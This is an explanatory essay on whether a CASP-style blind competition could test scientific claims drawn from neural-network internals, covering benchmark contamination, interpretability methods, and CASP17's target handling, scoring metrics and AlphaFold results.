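# Community Blind Assessment, on the Model of CASP, as a Test of Scientific Claims Read Out of Neural Networks

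## Blind tests and claims read out of a network

In a blind assessment, people submit predictions before they can see the answers, and someone else scores them. The best-known one in science is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups calculate the structures of proteins and other large biological molecules before experimenters have made those structures public, and independent assessors judge the results.

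Researchers have begun to make a kind of scientific claim that CASP never had to assess. They train a neural network on scientific or medical data, examine the numbers inside it, and use what they find to propose something about proteins or patients. It is an open question whether a standing competition modeled on CASP could assess these claims. The answer depends largely on what makes a test blind and on exactly what the researchers are proposing.

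### What makes a test blind

In a blind assessment, each item to predict, such as one protein with an unpublished structure, is a target. The predictor, the group or automated server that submits an answer, must commit to it before the correct answer is available. The assessor, an independent expert who may not compete in the category, must score the entries. CASP's assessors also judge the entries blindly, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes the experiment as "double-blind" and counts blind, independent exercises among the main reasons that structure prediction became accurate.

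A fixed public benchmark does not meet the first condition. Its makers publish a set of questions and answers once, and anyone can run it afterwards. This takes little effort and lets people compare systems built years apart. But because the answers are public, a network trained on large amounts of internet text may already have been trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that researchers gave language models a few items from a benchmark and let them continue the text. Some models produced further test items, with answers, that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and their reference solutions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the share was 9%, so equal HumanEval scores from these two models would mean quite different things. Benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench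 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a set of software tasks the company had published only eighteen months before as "increasingly contaminated".

Hiding the answers solves part of this problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test set closes only one route to inflated scores. Scores also depend on the software around the system and on how hard the testers try to get its best performance. A system that acts on its own can also encounter contaminated material during the test, after its training has ended. An unpublished protein structure is safe from leaks both in training and during the test, as long as the experimenters keep it private.

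In the other common test, a team trains a method on part of its data and measures it on the rest. The team keeps the held-back answers out of training but can see them itself, and it also chooses the split, the measure and the rival methods. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, complained that referees and journals require authors to compare their own algorithms with other people's, and that the authors' algorithm then wins far more often than is believable.

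Honest teams also make mistakes here. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, keep a running list of cases in which information about the test answers leaked into the modelling, covering 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Some teams prepared their training and test data together. Others gave the method a variable that stood in for the answer, or tested it on cases unlike those their conclusion was about. In research on predicting civil wars, complex methods lost their advantage over decades-old logistic regression once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. The two do not attribute such failures to carelessness, and Narayanan admits to several of his own.

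In *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress*, Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues (2025) describe one intermediate arrangement, "model-to-data" testing, in which predictors send their software into a secure environment and the test data never leave it. They also warn that many benchmarks in biology cannot yet prevent leaks from large networks that others have already trained.

### Three ways of reading the internals

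A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that govern each calculation, and the network then computes new intermediate values for every input. The weights and intermediate values together are the network's internals. Anyone who has the network can print out all of them, but it is hard to say what they mean because, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training procedure, not the machinery that comes out of it. Early researchers looked at single units and found that many respond to several unrelated things. Later work has therefore looked for features. A feature is a single unit or, more often, a direction (a particular combination of many units) that responds to a recognisable pattern in the input.

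Suppose a hospital trains a network on photographs of the back of the eye to predict which patients will develop kidney disease within five years. The network does better than the hospital's specialists, and a researcher wants to know why.

She might start with a **probe**, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values. She picks a concept, say smoking, and labels several thousand photographs by whether the patient smokes. She runs them through the network, records the values at one stage, and trains the classifier to recover the label from those values alone. If it succeeds on photographs that it was not trained on, information about smoking is present at that stage. A probe has two weaknesses as a tool for discovery. It can only find concepts that she thought of and labelled beforehand, and finding information does not show that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues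 (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Probing found many kinds of information in networks between 2016 and 2019, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

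A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal values as a combination of a few features at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, set out the arithmetic. Let x be the list of internal values for one input. An encoder turns x into a new list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training reduces the quantity

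‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so that a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The list z can be longer than x, which leaves room for a great many patterns overall while any one input calls on only a handful. (Another version simply keeps the K largest entries and deletes the others.)

The features have no labels at first, and there are usually too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model some inputs on which a feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then check how well the proposed label predicts the feature's values. Early work on a small language model found features with labels such as "Arabic text".

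Opinion is divided on the value of these tools. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built directly on the network's own values. They reply that every task began with a concept already specified, and that the method's strength is finding concepts nobody had specified. That is the use that matters for discovery, but the features found may depend partly on the tool as well as on the network. Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can yield different individual features, even where the broader subspaces those features occupy stay the same.

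**Attribution** means estimating how much each feature contributes to an output. The direct method is to delete or replace a feature's value, run the rest of the network again and measure how much the output changes. This takes a lot of computation when there are many features, so researchers often use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. If the output is y and the feature's value is zᵢ, deleting the feature should lower y by roughly zᵢ × ∂y/∂zᵢ. This estimate treats the network as linear near the current input, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the approximation is sometimes poor. They also cite tests in which certain gradient methods gave attributions that did not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data, although a real explanation should depend on them. Deletion can be unreliable too, because it can push a network into states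 that it never entered in training, and later parts of the network may partly make up for what is missing.

### Output, description and claim

Suppose the researcher finds a feature that activates strongly on photographs with unusually winding veins, and attribution assigns it a large share of the high-risk predictions. The researcher could then make three different claims.

| Statement | In the example | What would settle it |
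|---|---|---|
| Output | This patient will develop kidney disease within five years. | Following the patient for five years |
| Description | The network gave a high risk because the veins in the photograph wind. | Experiments on the network, such as straightening the veins in the image and watching the output |
| Claim about the world | In people, winding veins in the eye are an early sign of kidney disease. | Measurements on patients, with or without the network |

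A description is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it is true of the world. The claim from internals is what someone infers about patients from that description.

Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the patient does fall ill, but the network was reacting to the colour cast of an old camera that only the kidney clinic used. The output was right, but the description was wrong, and winding veins may have nothing to do with kidneys. Now suppose the network does respond to the veins, as experiments on it confirm, but the link between veins and kidney disease was an accident of one hospital's records and holds nowhere else. The description is faithful, but the claim is false, and a patient with winding veins stays well despite the network's warning. Finally, suppose the researcher is right that winding veins are an early sign of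 kidney disease, but only by luck, because the network never used them. It was estimating each patient's age, and she mislabelled the feature. The output is also wrong, because the patient stays healthy.

CASP's record concerns predicted structures. A group submits a structure, and the assessors score it against the measured one, however the group arrived at it. Hu and colleagues give the reason for caution in moving from a description of a network to a claim about the world. The network may reach its answers by computations quite unlike the processes that produced its training data. A mechanism found in a network is therefore a source of hypotheses about the world, which need evidence from outside the network, such as new datasets or experiments.

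### The hope, and the trouble with plausible stories

If a network outperforms the tools that people have designed in some science, Sharkey and colleagues write, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Researchers study such networks in the hope of learning it. Sharkey and colleagues ask what people could learn about protein folding from a successful predictor of protein structure, or about disease from a superhuman reader of medical scans. Training a network on data and then studying what it has learned is called "microscope AI", and researchers have already tried it on subjects as different as chess and immune cells.

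This idea has some support. Researchers who analyzed a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it used a Fourier transform, a method they had not expected and understood only afterwards. But better performance alone is weak evidence of new knowledge. The hospital's network might weigh familiar signs more consistently than tired specialists do, or it might have found a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, a real pattern in the photographs but not a discovery about fish. Even real novelty can be modest. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" for a concept that the researcher could not have named in advance as the answer. Such a concept may be as ordinary as surprise, if surprise turns out to predict which headlines people click on.

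A plausible description is little help in telling these cases apart. People can usually find a theme in the inputs that most strongly activate some part of a network, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which people found convincing themes for arbitrarily chosen directions. In another study, people assigned very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an early language model, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Sharkey and colleagues also complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated such interpretations as conclusions rather than hypotheses.

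Selection makes matters worse. A researcher looking through thousands of features will naturally stop at one that makes medical sense. Its plausibility mostly reflects what doctors already believe, but the aim was to find something they had missed, which could well look odd at first. How plausible or odd a feature looks is therefore no substitute for a test.

People disagree about whether a blind competition could supply that test. Some think organisers can extend CASP's format to claims read out of a network's internals. Others think the format does not transfer directly, and a third group would put the effort into other tests of network explanations, such as checking them against facts that a network's makers have planted in it. The three views differ on whether assessors can score such varied claims on a common scale, whether a correct prediction counts in favour of the reading of the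 internals behind it, and whether organisers can find enough answers and keep them hidden.

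## How CASP tests a prediction

In July 2026, during its seventeenth round (CASP17), CASP gave predictors the sequences of METTL16, a human protein, and MALAT1, an RNA molecule, and asked them to predict the three-dimensional shape of the complex the two form. Following this target from the laboratory to the published rankings shows who knows the answer at each stage and how assessors rank the predictions.

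### From the laboratory to the predictors

CASP does no experiments. It relies on laboratories that have solved a structure, or soon will, and are willing to withhold it for some weeks. For CASP17 the organisers mainly wanted structures that current networks get wrong. They told experimenters that, as a rule of thumb, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's structure-predicting network, can already produce a high-quality model of it. In return for targets, the organisers invite laboratories to co-author papers in the journal issue on the round.

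Laboratories had until 10 July to propose a target. They could fill in a web form, send an email, or tick a box while depositing the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of molecular structures. At this point the organisers need only the sequence (the order of the building blocks along each chain) and an estimated release date. They reply within three days.

If the organisers accept the structure as a target, the laboratory can't make it public before the prediction window closes. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* rule out preprints, abstracts and pictures on a web page. The laboratory must be able to hold the structure back for at least four weeks after proposing it, and the PDB withholds entries for eight weeks if they are ticked as CASP targets. The laboratory can send the coordinates, which are the measured positions of the atoms, as late as 1 September,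 so the organisers may not have the answer while people are trying to predict it.

Even if one laboratory keeps a target's structure secret, a rival working on the same molecule may publish it. According to CASP's *Target List* (2026), CASP released a complex of a cloverleaf RNA and a protein called 3C on 4 June, then cancelled the target the next day because another group's structure had come out. Predictors can also have inside knowledge. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that CASP relied on one group to disclose that it had experimental data on an RNA target, and the assessors left that group's predictions for the target out of the ranking.

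### Deadlines, entrants and models

The target list gives the dates for METTL16/MALAT1, and the timetable for the whole round supplies the last two rows.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 July | CASP releases the target as M1435, without the number of copies of each chain |
| 19 July | Servers' models are due |
| 30 July | Human groups' models are due; CASP releases the target again as M2435, with the number of copies |
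| 3 August | Servers' new models are due |
| 13 August | Human groups' new models are due |
| 13–16 August | Groups estimate the accuracy of the submitted models |
| 1 September | Last day for laboratories to deliver coordinates |
| End of November | Results and conference |

A server is a program that receives the sequence from CASP's computer and has to return its models without human help, usually within 72 hours. A human group usually has two weeks and may combine any programs with whatever its members know, such as that a related protein folds in an unusual way. The separate deadlines let assessors see what a method achieves alone and what experts can add to it. Servers should attempt every target, and CASP reserves some targets for them alone.

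CASP's *Registration Instructions* generally allow a predictor to belong to one human group and one server group. A laboratory that wants to register more groups must give a reason, such as testing two methods that work on different principles. The assessors and organisers later review the extra groups and may disqualify any that turn out to be much the same. Without this limit, a laboratory could enter a dozen near-copies of one program and advertise whichever scored best.

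By early June, about six weeks into the season, CASP (2026) had counted 269 registered groups (195 human groups and 74 servers) and 25,945 submissions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that by the end of CASP16, 110 research groups had used 200 methods to make over 128,000 submissions on 101 targets. One laboratory can run more than one registered group, so the 269 registered groups are more comparable to CASP16's 200 methods than to its 110 research groups.

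For most targets, a group may submit up to five models, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Predictors label the one they think is best as model 1, as *Biological and functional relevance of CASP predictions* explains. Assessors can score either model 1 or the best of the five. Suppose a group's models 1 to 5 score 55, 62, 88, 60 and 58 out of 100. The group gets 55 if assessors use model 1 and 88 if they use the best model. The scores differ because the group's method produced a model close to the right answer, but the group did not recognise it as the best.

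The CASP16 assessors of RNA and DNA structures scored each group on the best of its five models. They wanted to be lenient while accuracy in that area was still modest, and they noted that these molecules may adopt more than one shape in solution, so the measured structure may not be the only correct one. But outside a competition, nobody picks out the best model for biologists, so they have to rely on the model that the method ranks first.

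### Releasing complexes twice

Proteins often work in complexes of several chains, called subunits. A complex's stoichiometry is the number of copies of each subunit it contains. CASP writes it as letters and numbers, so A2B1 means two copies of one chain and one of another. CASP listed the stoichiometry of METTL16/MALAT1 as "UNK", for unknown, in the first release and as A1B1C1, one copy each of three chains, in the second.

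Until CASP16, the organisers always supplied the stoichiometry of protein complexes, although a researcher who starts from a sequence may not know it. Without it, predictors must first work out how many copies of each chain the complex contains. A group that builds a pair when the real complex is a ring of six will get the complex wrong, however well it has modelled the single chain.

The second release separates two sources of error. A group's first-stage model of a complex may be poor because it has the wrong number of copies, or because it has the right number but arranges them badly. If the group's model is good once CASP supplies the number, the earlier error was in the number. If the model is still poor, the method cannot arrange the parts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in CASP16 many groups found and used the right stoichiometry for about 70% of targets, usually by looking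 it up in related complexes.

The two stages are harder to compare for human groups, because in the second stage they get more than the number of copies. They also get another two weeks to work and, about three days after the second release, a large set of models from MassiveFold, a tool that runs AlphaFold many times to produce varied answers. Any of these may explain a human group's improvement. The servers' deadline falls before the MassiveFold models arrive, so the difference between a server's two attempts better isolates the effect of knowing the number of copies.

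CASP16 tested parts of the prediction process separately. In one phase predictors weren't told the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain a complex contains), in another they were, and in a third they also had MassiveFold models, in most cases 8,040 per target. Structure-predicting networks usually take in an alignment, a stack of related sequences from other organisms, and a group can do well by collecting a better one. CASP16 therefore also asked for an optional sixth model, for which every group had to use alignments from the same standard tool, so that any remaining differences would come from the networks. The idea was sound, but each added stage requires more work from volunteers, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the insights from all these extra challenges as limited because few groups took part and the designs had flaws.

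### Scoring one model

Once the coordinates arrive, a computer can compare each model with the measured structure. For a protein chain, the best-known score is GDT_TS, the total score of the Global Distance Test. It uses one atom from each amino acid, the building block of proteins. This is the C-alpha, a central carbon atom, and the C-alphas together trace the course of the chain. A program turns and shifts the model as a rigid body to lay it over the measured structure, tries many such superpositions, and finds how many C-alphas it can bring close to their measured positions. It does this for four distances, in angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring C-alphas in a chain are usually about 3.8 angstroms apart). The score is the average:

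GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of C-alphas that the program can place within 1 angstrom of their measured positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages for 2, 4 and 8 angstroms. If a model's four percentages are 60, 75, 90 and 98, its GDT_TS is their average, 80.75 out of a possible 100.

An atom within 1 angstrom also lies within the three wider limits and so counts four times, while an atom 6 angstroms out counts only once. An atom more than 8 angstroms out adds nothing, however far away it is. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares every distance, averages the squares and takes the root. If 95 of a chain's 100 C-alphas are exactly right and a loose tail of five lies 20 angstroms off, the RMSD with the good part laid over the measured structure is √(5 × 400 / 100), or about 4.5 angstroms. A model in which every atom is 4.5 angstroms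 out has the same RMSD, though it is much less useful. GDT_TS gives the model with the loose tail 95 and the other model 25. *Selecting Near-Native Protein Structures from Predicted Decoy Sets* notes that GDT_TS is less sensitive than RMSD to small fragments that have moved, because it uses several thresholds.

When most models are good, assessors need a finer measure. *Making Use of Averaging Methods in MODELLER for Protein Structure Prediction* describes GDT_HA, the high-accuracy version, which replaces the four limits with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 angstroms. If 35% of the C-alphas in the model above lie within 0.5 angstroms, its GDT_HA is (35 + 60 + 75 + 90) / 4, or 65.

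GDT_TS leaves out the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain, although these often determine what a protein binds to. It can also exaggerate an error, because it depends on laying the whole model over the whole structure at once. For a protein made of two equal halves joined by a hinge, a model might have both halves exactly right but the hinge at the wrong angle. The program can fit only one half at a time, and if the other half ends up more than 8 angstroms away, the score is about 50. This affects large proteins more, since a small error in the middle of a long chain moves everything after it out of place. The CASP16 assessors of single proteins found that larger items tended to score lower for this reason, and took size into account when identifying the difficult ones.

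To deal with hinges, the assessors split targets into evaluation units and score each unit separately. A unit is a single domain (a compact part of a protein), or several domains together if most groups could predict their relative positions. The assessors therefore decide what counts as one item partly by how well the groups did.

The local distance difference test, lDDT, avoids superposition altogether. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* gives the recipe. List all pairs of atoms that lie within 15 angstroms of each other in the measured structure. For each pair, compare that distance with the distance between the same two atoms in the model. Then

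lDDT = 100 × (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4

where f₀.₅ is the fraction of pairs whose distance in the model is right to within 0.5 angstroms, and so on for 1, 2 and 4. If two atoms are 10 angstroms apart in the measured structure and 11.5 in the model, the pair fails the two strict tests and passes the two loose ones, which earns it half marks.

The hinged protein scores well on lDDT because every distance within each half is right, and only distances across the hinge can be wrong. lDDT can use all atoms, including those in side chains, and it scores each amino acid as well as the whole model. According to *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*, it also penalises models with serious violations of chemical geometry. Because lDDT tolerates moving domains, CAMEO, another project that assesses structure predictions, can use it without human involvement.

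lDDT takes its list of atom pairs from the measured structure, so it leaves out pairs that are really far apart but that a model wrongly places close together. This matters most at the interfaces between subunits. For these, the CASP16 assessors of accuracy estimates used a variant of lDDT that also counts contacts found only in the model.

To score predictions of a complex such as METTL16/MALAT1, assessors combine several measures. In CASP16, the formula for complexes of protein with RNA or DNA gave 30% of the weight to overall shape, measured by GDT_TS, lDDT and a related score, and 70% to three measures of the interface. Other experts could reasonably have chosen different weights, since the choice depends on a judgement about what matters in a complex.

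### Combining easy and hard targets

A GDT_TS of 60 might be the worst result on one target and the best on another. Assessors therefore convert each score into a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average on that target:

Z = (group's score − average of all groups) / standard deviation of all groups

They then add up each group's Z-scores over all targets. One very poor model can lower the average and inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other groups' scores. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes CASP's traditional remedy. Assessors calculate the average and standard deviation, set aside any score more than two (sometimes three) standard deviations below the average, and recalculate both from the remaining scores. They use the new figures to calculate the final Z-scores,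 then set every negative Z-score to zero. The assessors of RNA and DNA structures also set aside scores two or more standard deviations below the average before recalculating.

In the invented example below, six groups predict an easy and a hard target. On the easy target, the six scores average 80, with a standard deviation of 22.5. Group F's score of 30 is 2.2 standard deviations below the average, so the assessors set it aside. The other five scores average 90, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

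| Group | Easy: score | Easy: Z | Hard: score | Hard: Z | Sum, negatives raised to 0 | Sum, lowest Z is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 1.41 | 50 | 0.76 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| B | 92 | 0.71 | 45 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| C | 90 | 0.00 | 30 | −0.76 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| D | 88 | −0.71 | 35 | −0.38 | 0.00 | −1.09 |
| E | 86 | −1.41 | 20 | −1.51 | 0.00 | −2.93 |
| F | 30 | −21.2 | 60 | 1.51 | 1.51 | −0.49 |

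Group F has the lowest average score, 45. Yet when negative Z-scores are raised to zero, it comes second, ahead of the steadier Group B, because its failure on the easy target counts as zero and its success on the hard one counts in full. If the assessors set the floor at −2 instead, F drops to third. Assessors can use a floor of zero to encourage groups to try risky new methods, or a lower floor to help readers find methods they can trust on every protein.

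Assessors must also decide how to score targets that a group skips. Fadini and colleagues mostly gave a missing prediction a Z-score of zero, which is the score of an average prediction and, once they had raised negative scores to zero, of a bad one too. A group could then skip the targets it expected to do badly on with little penalty, so assessors also set a minimum level of participation. The minimum was 60% of the targets in a category for RNA and DNA structures, and 80% for most tests of accuracy estimates.

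Z-scores also magnify small differences when everyone does well. Group A's lead of 4 points over the average on the easy target gives it a higher Z-score than its lead of 10 points on the hard one. Because a Z-score only compares a group with the others in the same round, a group can rank first with useless models. To judge the state of the field, readers need the unconverted scores, preferably next to those of a standard program. In CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the best groups with AlphaFold3 and with ColabFold, a public server that runs the earlier AlphaFold2.

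### Predictors' estimates of their own accuracy

CASP asks predictors to state how accurate they expect each part of a model to be, because a model can be excellent overall but wrong in the part someone needs. A chemist designing a drug, for example, may care about one pocket on the surface of a protein. If the model is wrong there, its high average score will mislead her, and she has no measured structure to check it against. CASP (2026) calls a model without reliable accuracy estimates "of very limited value".

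Predictors used to estimate how far each atom in their model would be from its measured position. That distance depends on how the assessors superpose the two structures, and the assessors define their evaluation units only after the predictions are made. Since CASP15, the standard estimate has been pLDDT, which predicts the lDDT score that each part of the model will receive. Once the assessors have the measured structure, they calculate the actual lDDT and compare it with the prediction.

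Suppose a group predicts scores of 90, 80 and 70 for three amino acids, and the real scores are 88, 60 and 72. The errors are 2, 20 and −2. Fadini and colleagues scored such estimates by the root of the average squared error, which here is √(408 / 3), or about 11.7. A correlation coefficient, which measures whether high estimates go with high scores, would give a perfect mark to a method whose estimates are always exactly 20 points too high, even though people who use the models take the estimates at face value. The assessors also checked all five models, because they held that a method should indicate when its model is bad.

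They also tested whether the estimates were useful in practice. Crystallographers can use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. Fadini and colleagues calculated how much more a model would help with this if each atom were weighted by its pLDDT than if the model were left unweighted.

CASP also has a contest for estimating the accuracy of other groups' models. For METTL16/MALAT1 it ran from 13 to 16 August, after the last models had been submitted. In CASP17 the organisers dropped single proteins from this contest because predictors' estimates of their own protein models had become consistently reliable. They also began asking predictors to estimate the accuracy of their own models of RNA, DNA and complexes of proteins with small molecules.

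### Assessors, abstracts and the published ranking

The organisers invite an assessor or a team of assessors for each category. In CASP17, Janani Durairaj of the University of Basel judged complexes of proteins with small molecules, and Marta Szachniuk, Maciej Antczak and Eric Westhof judged RNA. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and predictors may not contact them directly but must send any questions to the organisers. Some categories have more than one group of assessors. Two teams judged RNA structures separately in CASP16, and CAPRI, a sister organisation that specialises in protein interactions, helps to assess complexes. METTL16/MALAT1 was also on CAPRI's list.

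Assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add their own. Fadini and colleagues had to do so in CASP16, when CASP asked groups to pick the five best of the thousands of MassiveFold models for a target. For each measure of quality, the assessors subtracted the total score of a group's five picks from the total score of the five best models. If the best five scored 90 each and the group's picks scored 90, 88, 85, 85 and 82, the error was 450 − 430, or 20. If all the models were equally good, any five picks would give an error of zero.

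The measures overlapped, however, so adding up the errors would have punished one misplaced segment several times over. They combined them with the formula

P = r Σ⁻¹ rᵀ

where r is the list of a group's errors on the different measures and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how far the measures rise and fall together across all the models. If the measures were unrelated, P would simply be the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the variance of its measure. Where two measures move together, the formula corrects for what they share.

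This freedom lets CASP keep up with new kinds of prediction, but it also lets assessors settle part of the scoring after the answers are in. They might unintentionally choose a measure that favours the kind of method they like. Blind judging reduces this risk. CASP also tries to score the results by the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see how a change in the measures affected the ranking.

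In September each group must submit an abstract describing its method. Groups that don't are not recognized by the assessors and cannot give a talk at the conference. The abstracts let assessors look for reasons behind the scores. In CASP16, 69 of the groups that modelled single proteins described their methods, so the assessors could compare those that had used AlphaFold3 with those that had not. AlphaFold3 users did better on average. But the groups chose their own tools, and stronger groups may have adopted AlphaFold3 sooner, so the comparison is weaker evidence of a method's quality than a score is of a model's accuracy.

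In November the organisers invite talks from the groups with the most accurate models and from those with the most interesting methods. CASP17's results came out around the time of the conference in Rome at the end of the month. CASP ranks entrants separately by category, stage and type of entrant, so there is no single winner. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first for protein complexes overall, both in the first stage and in the two stages combined. The team also came first in predicting stoichiometry. For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, the class that includes METTL16/MALAT1, it came first only among servers, with both stages combined. Xinhua got the news from the supercomputing centre, which is part of the winning team.

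The full assessments take longer to appear. The papers on CASP16, which ran in 2024, filled the January 2026 issue of the journal *Proteins*. The assessors publish their rankings and reasoning there, and successful predictors describe their methods. The laboratories that supplied the targets also contribute papers, in which they judge whether the predictors' models of their molecules capture the features that matter for function.

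## The case for extending CASP's format

The main argument for using CASP's rules to judge scientific claims read out of neural networks is their record in structure prediction. Since 1994, hiding the answers from predictors and using outside scorers has made one surprising success believable almost at once and shown that other reported successes were premature.

### Tests before CASP

In the early 1990s, researchers usually tested a prediction method on proteins with published structures. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, this practice risked biasing the predictions towards the known results, even when researchers were careful. A researcher who can see the right answer may, without intending to cheat, keep adjusting a program until its model looks right. The program has then been fitted to that protein, so its success there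 is poor evidence of how well it will do on the next one.

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and from then on predictors had to submit their predictions before seeing the experimental structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the early assessments centred on whether the methods were useful at all. Tests on published structures had evidently left that question open. By CASP16, assessors were mostly asking how close the field was to no longer needing experiments.

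Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, or about 80 a round. Because each round uses new molecules, a group gains little by tuning its program to the last round's answers.

### Why people believed the AlphaFold results

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won CASP13 in 2018 with the first version of AlphaFold. According to CASP, this was the first round in which predictors computed the folds of most proteins correctly. (A protein's fold is the overall course of its chain through space.) Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, described the reaction among specialists in a widely read blog post. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* quotes him describing a "broad sense of existential angst". He and his colleagues worried that industrial laboratories would do the best research and leave little for academic groups.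 They had good reason to look for a flaw in DeepMind's result, but the worry AlQuraishi described assumed that the result was sound.

Two years later, at CASP14, AlphaFold2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 proteins as accurately as experiments could, according to The Decoder. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measure the jump across the whole field using the best model that any group submitted for each evaluation unit. The median GDT_TS of these models was above 90 out of 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this result to the arrival of AlphaFold2, although the figure is not AlphaFold2's own score.

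Accuracy on single proteins has risen little since then, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most of the remaining disagreement between models and measured structures comes from the experiments. Measured structures contain errors, so even a perfect model would not match them exactly. In CASP16, one assessor compared models and measured structures with the raw microscope data and suggested possible improvements to three measured structures.

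Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) reports that hundreds of scientists watched the CASP14 conference online in December 2020. DeepMind did not publish its main paper on AlphaFold2 until the following year, but outsiders could believe the result before then because they had to rely very little on DeepMind's own claims. The company had not chosen the proteins or the measures, or seen the answers. Its competitors worked on the same sequences in the same months. With nearly 100 proteins, luck was not a serious explanation. Favouritism was also unlikely. In CASP12, for example, the assessors reported their conclusions before they learned the groups' identities.

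People can trust a network's CASP score without understanding the network or having a copy of it. This favours the format now that companies build many of the strongest networks and keep some of them private. DeepMind at first kept the weights of AlphaFold3 confidential, but the CASP16 organisers could still compare the network with the entrants by sending sequences to its public server.

CASP15 in 2022 brought a similar jump for protein complexes. The organisers track it with the interface contact score, ICS, which combines two fractions:

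ICS = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's contacts between chains that are real, and R is the share of the real contacts that the model contains. If the real complex has 50 contacts and a model has 40, of which 30 are real, then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and the ICS is about 0.67. Predicting contacts everywhere would lower P and predicting only a few safe ones would lower R, so neither would produce a high score.

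Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the rise in this score between CASP14 and CASP15 huge and attribute it directly to AlphaFold methods. CAPRI scored the CASP15 round with its own measures. Its assessment, *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, covered 21,941 models of 37 targets, with about 70 groups attempting each target.

### Where blind scoring checked optimism

The results of CASP16 in 2024 were more mixed, and gave less reason than these two rounds to expect that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would soon solve the remaining problems in structural biology.

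*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the target complexes to high accuracy. According to the paper's preprint, the hardest targets made up more than 30% of the total, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. Scores had improved moderately since CASP15, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that an easier set of targets may explain some of the gain.

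Many of the hardest targets were antibodies bound to their antigens. An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, its antigen, and exactly how it binds matters a great deal to drug developers. Networks usually rely partly on evolutionary evidence to predict how two proteins bind. When the proteins have evolved together for millions of years, a change on one side of the interface often goes with a change on the other, and an alignment of related sequences shows the pattern. The body makes a new antibody in weeks, so there is no such shared history to learn from.

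One entrant, the kozakovvajda group, did much better than the others, succeeding on over 60% of the antibody-antigen targets. The preprint emphasises that AlphaFold was not the group's primary modelling framework. The group used an older technique called docking, in which a program tries many ways of fitting two molecules together and rates them by physical rules. But it also used several versions of AlphaFold to refine and extend the results, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success is due to docking. They also count only eight targets in this category, and the group scored poorly on three, so one more failure would have lowered its success rate to half. The result is a good reason to try docking again, but only weak evidence of how often it will work.

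The results undercut optimism more sharply for RNA and DNA. CASP (2026) reports that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones in CASP16 and a later code competition on RNA, despite claims that deep learning had solved the problem of computing these structures. Both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was already known.

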